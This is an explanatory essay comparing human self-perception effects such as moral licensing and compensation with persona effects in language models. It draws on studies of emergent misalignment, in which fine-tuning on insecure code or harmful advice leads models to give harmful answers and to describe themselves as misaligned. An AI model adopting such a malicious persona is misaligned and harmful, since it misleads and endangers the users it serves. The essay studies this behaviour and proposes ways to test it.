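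The reason for this split between the datasets is unclear. Preliminary work on the activations suggested that each model represents harmful behavior and self-description along nearly unrelated directions, so training might strengthen one without changing the other. But the split also matches who made the data, since one team created the financial, sports and medical datasets and other researchers created the remaining three. Differences in how the examples were written could therefore matter as much as their subject. Rewriting the legal examples in the style of the medical ones, and vice versa, would separate the effect of style from that of subject.

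Even when a model's self-description matches its conduct, the model may not have inferred that description from its own behavior. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model enacting a malicious character will answer questions about itself as that character would. The same weights produce both the harmful advice and the unflattering description. As in the earlier mediation example, a common cause can make one appear to have produced the other.

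A better test would be to change a model's self-description and then check its behavior. Weckauff's team came close to this by adding 600 training examples in which the assistant claimed to be conscious. Adding them after the harmful training reduced both harmful answers and self-rated misalignment. But harmful answers fell about as much after examples in which the assistant denied being conscious, so the content of the claim didn't seem to matter. Both sets show an assistant talking calmly about being an AI, which may have been enough to restore its usual character. When the consciousness examples came before the harmful training, self-rated misalignment rose further while the rate of harmful answers barely changed. Self-description can therefore change without conduct, as well as the reverse.

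### How far a persona resembles a self-concept

La Cava and Tagarelli call their effects consistency-like and compensation-like, and Marks and colleagues describe the character that a model enacts. Neither team claims that a model has a moral self-image. The comparison below goes further than they do by inferring similarities and differences from separate experiments on people and models.

The most obvious difference is that emergent misalignment follows many acts, while the studies of people look at the effect of one. Emergent misalignment is much larger than any effect of a single act on people, but this doesn't show that personas change more easily than self-concepts. In the earlier example with two types of people, each helpful act doubled the odds that the woman was caring. Ten independent acts would multiply those odds by about 1,000, so the same process could produce a small change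 after one act and a large change after many.

However, the evidence from training examples doesn't seem to add up this simply. Thousands of nearly identical examples give little more evidence about a character than a few dozen would. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. A person who had spent years sabotaging other people's software probably wouldn't regain her own good opinion or anyone else's after 200 honest answers.

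Intent and choice matter in both self-perception theory and the persona account, but the evidence that they matter is mixed. In people, Burger and Caldwell's payment experiment supports the idea, but the multi-laboratory essay experiment doesn't. In models, the security-class control by Betley's team supports it, but Nadaf's replication doesn't.

Choice also means something different in the two cases. A person can decline to write an essay and can feel responsible for not declining. A model cannot refuse during fine-tuning, because the training example already contains the answer, so only the wording of the request can make the act look willing or unwilling. If offering GPT-4o a choice strengthened its response for similar reasons, the effect reflected what people who write freely tend to believe and needn't involve any sense of responsibility in the model.

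Self-concepts and personas differ most in what happens after a person or model infers a character from an act. People may use an act to judge what they are like, but they also want to think well of themselves, and in the worked example licensing and compensation both depended on that wish. The persona account includes the inference but no such wish, so a model that infers a character and then acts in character should show consistency after both good and bad deeds.

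The results from *Echoes of Deeds* fit the first half of that prediction. Good histories led the models to make better choices and never led to licensing, whereas Ferguson and colleagues found that the average effect of a good act in people is close to zero. The results fit the second half less well, since bad histories had little effect on the models. Fine-tuning on bad conduct clearly leads to more of it. This may be because fine-tuning provides more evidence than a history does, or because it changes the weights, and no experiment has yet separated the two explanations.

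A model could also show licensing or compensation without having a self-image to protect, because it has learned from text such as novels, in which people often repent or feel that they have earned a treat. If the prompt described Alex as someone who keeps a mental tally of good deeds, a capable model would probably make Alex ease off after doing one. This would be evidence that the model can predict how such people act. To argue for something closer to a self-image, researchers would have to find licensing in a model's ordinary conduct, when the prompt neither assigns it a character nor mentions human psychology.

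Being watched may affect licensing in people, but the model experiments can't show whether it matters for models because they didn't vary who would learn about the choice. A researcher could test this by telling the model either that Alex's neighbors will hear how much of the €30 was returned or that nobody will. But a model always produces its answer for someone, so an unobserved condition may be possible only within the story.

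The analogy seems weakest for guilt. The model experiments didn't measure a comparable state, but a model that had learned how guilt works in people might imitate the way it fades. The sample prompts of La Cava and Tagarelli date the past act to the previous week. If guilt over a small wrong fades within hours, the missing compensation would be no surprise, because a person wouldn't compensate a week later either. Changing "last week" to "five minutes ago" would be an easy way to test this explanation.

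Finally, temporary and lasting effects are more clearly separated in models than in human memory. An act mentioned in a prompt affects a model only while it remains in the text the model processes, but changes made by fine-tuning stay in the weights until further training alters them. Experiments with people mostly tracked the effects of an act for minutes or days, and nobody knows whether one act changes a person's self-concept for longer.

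The division may also be less clear for models that act on their own over long periods. La Cava and Tagarelli point out that such models increasingly carry records of earlier actions in their conversation history or memory. If a record of good conduct makes the next choice slightly better, the effect could last as long as the record does. Developers could test this by giving otherwise identical agents logs of their own good, neutral or bad conduct and comparing how they handle a new task.
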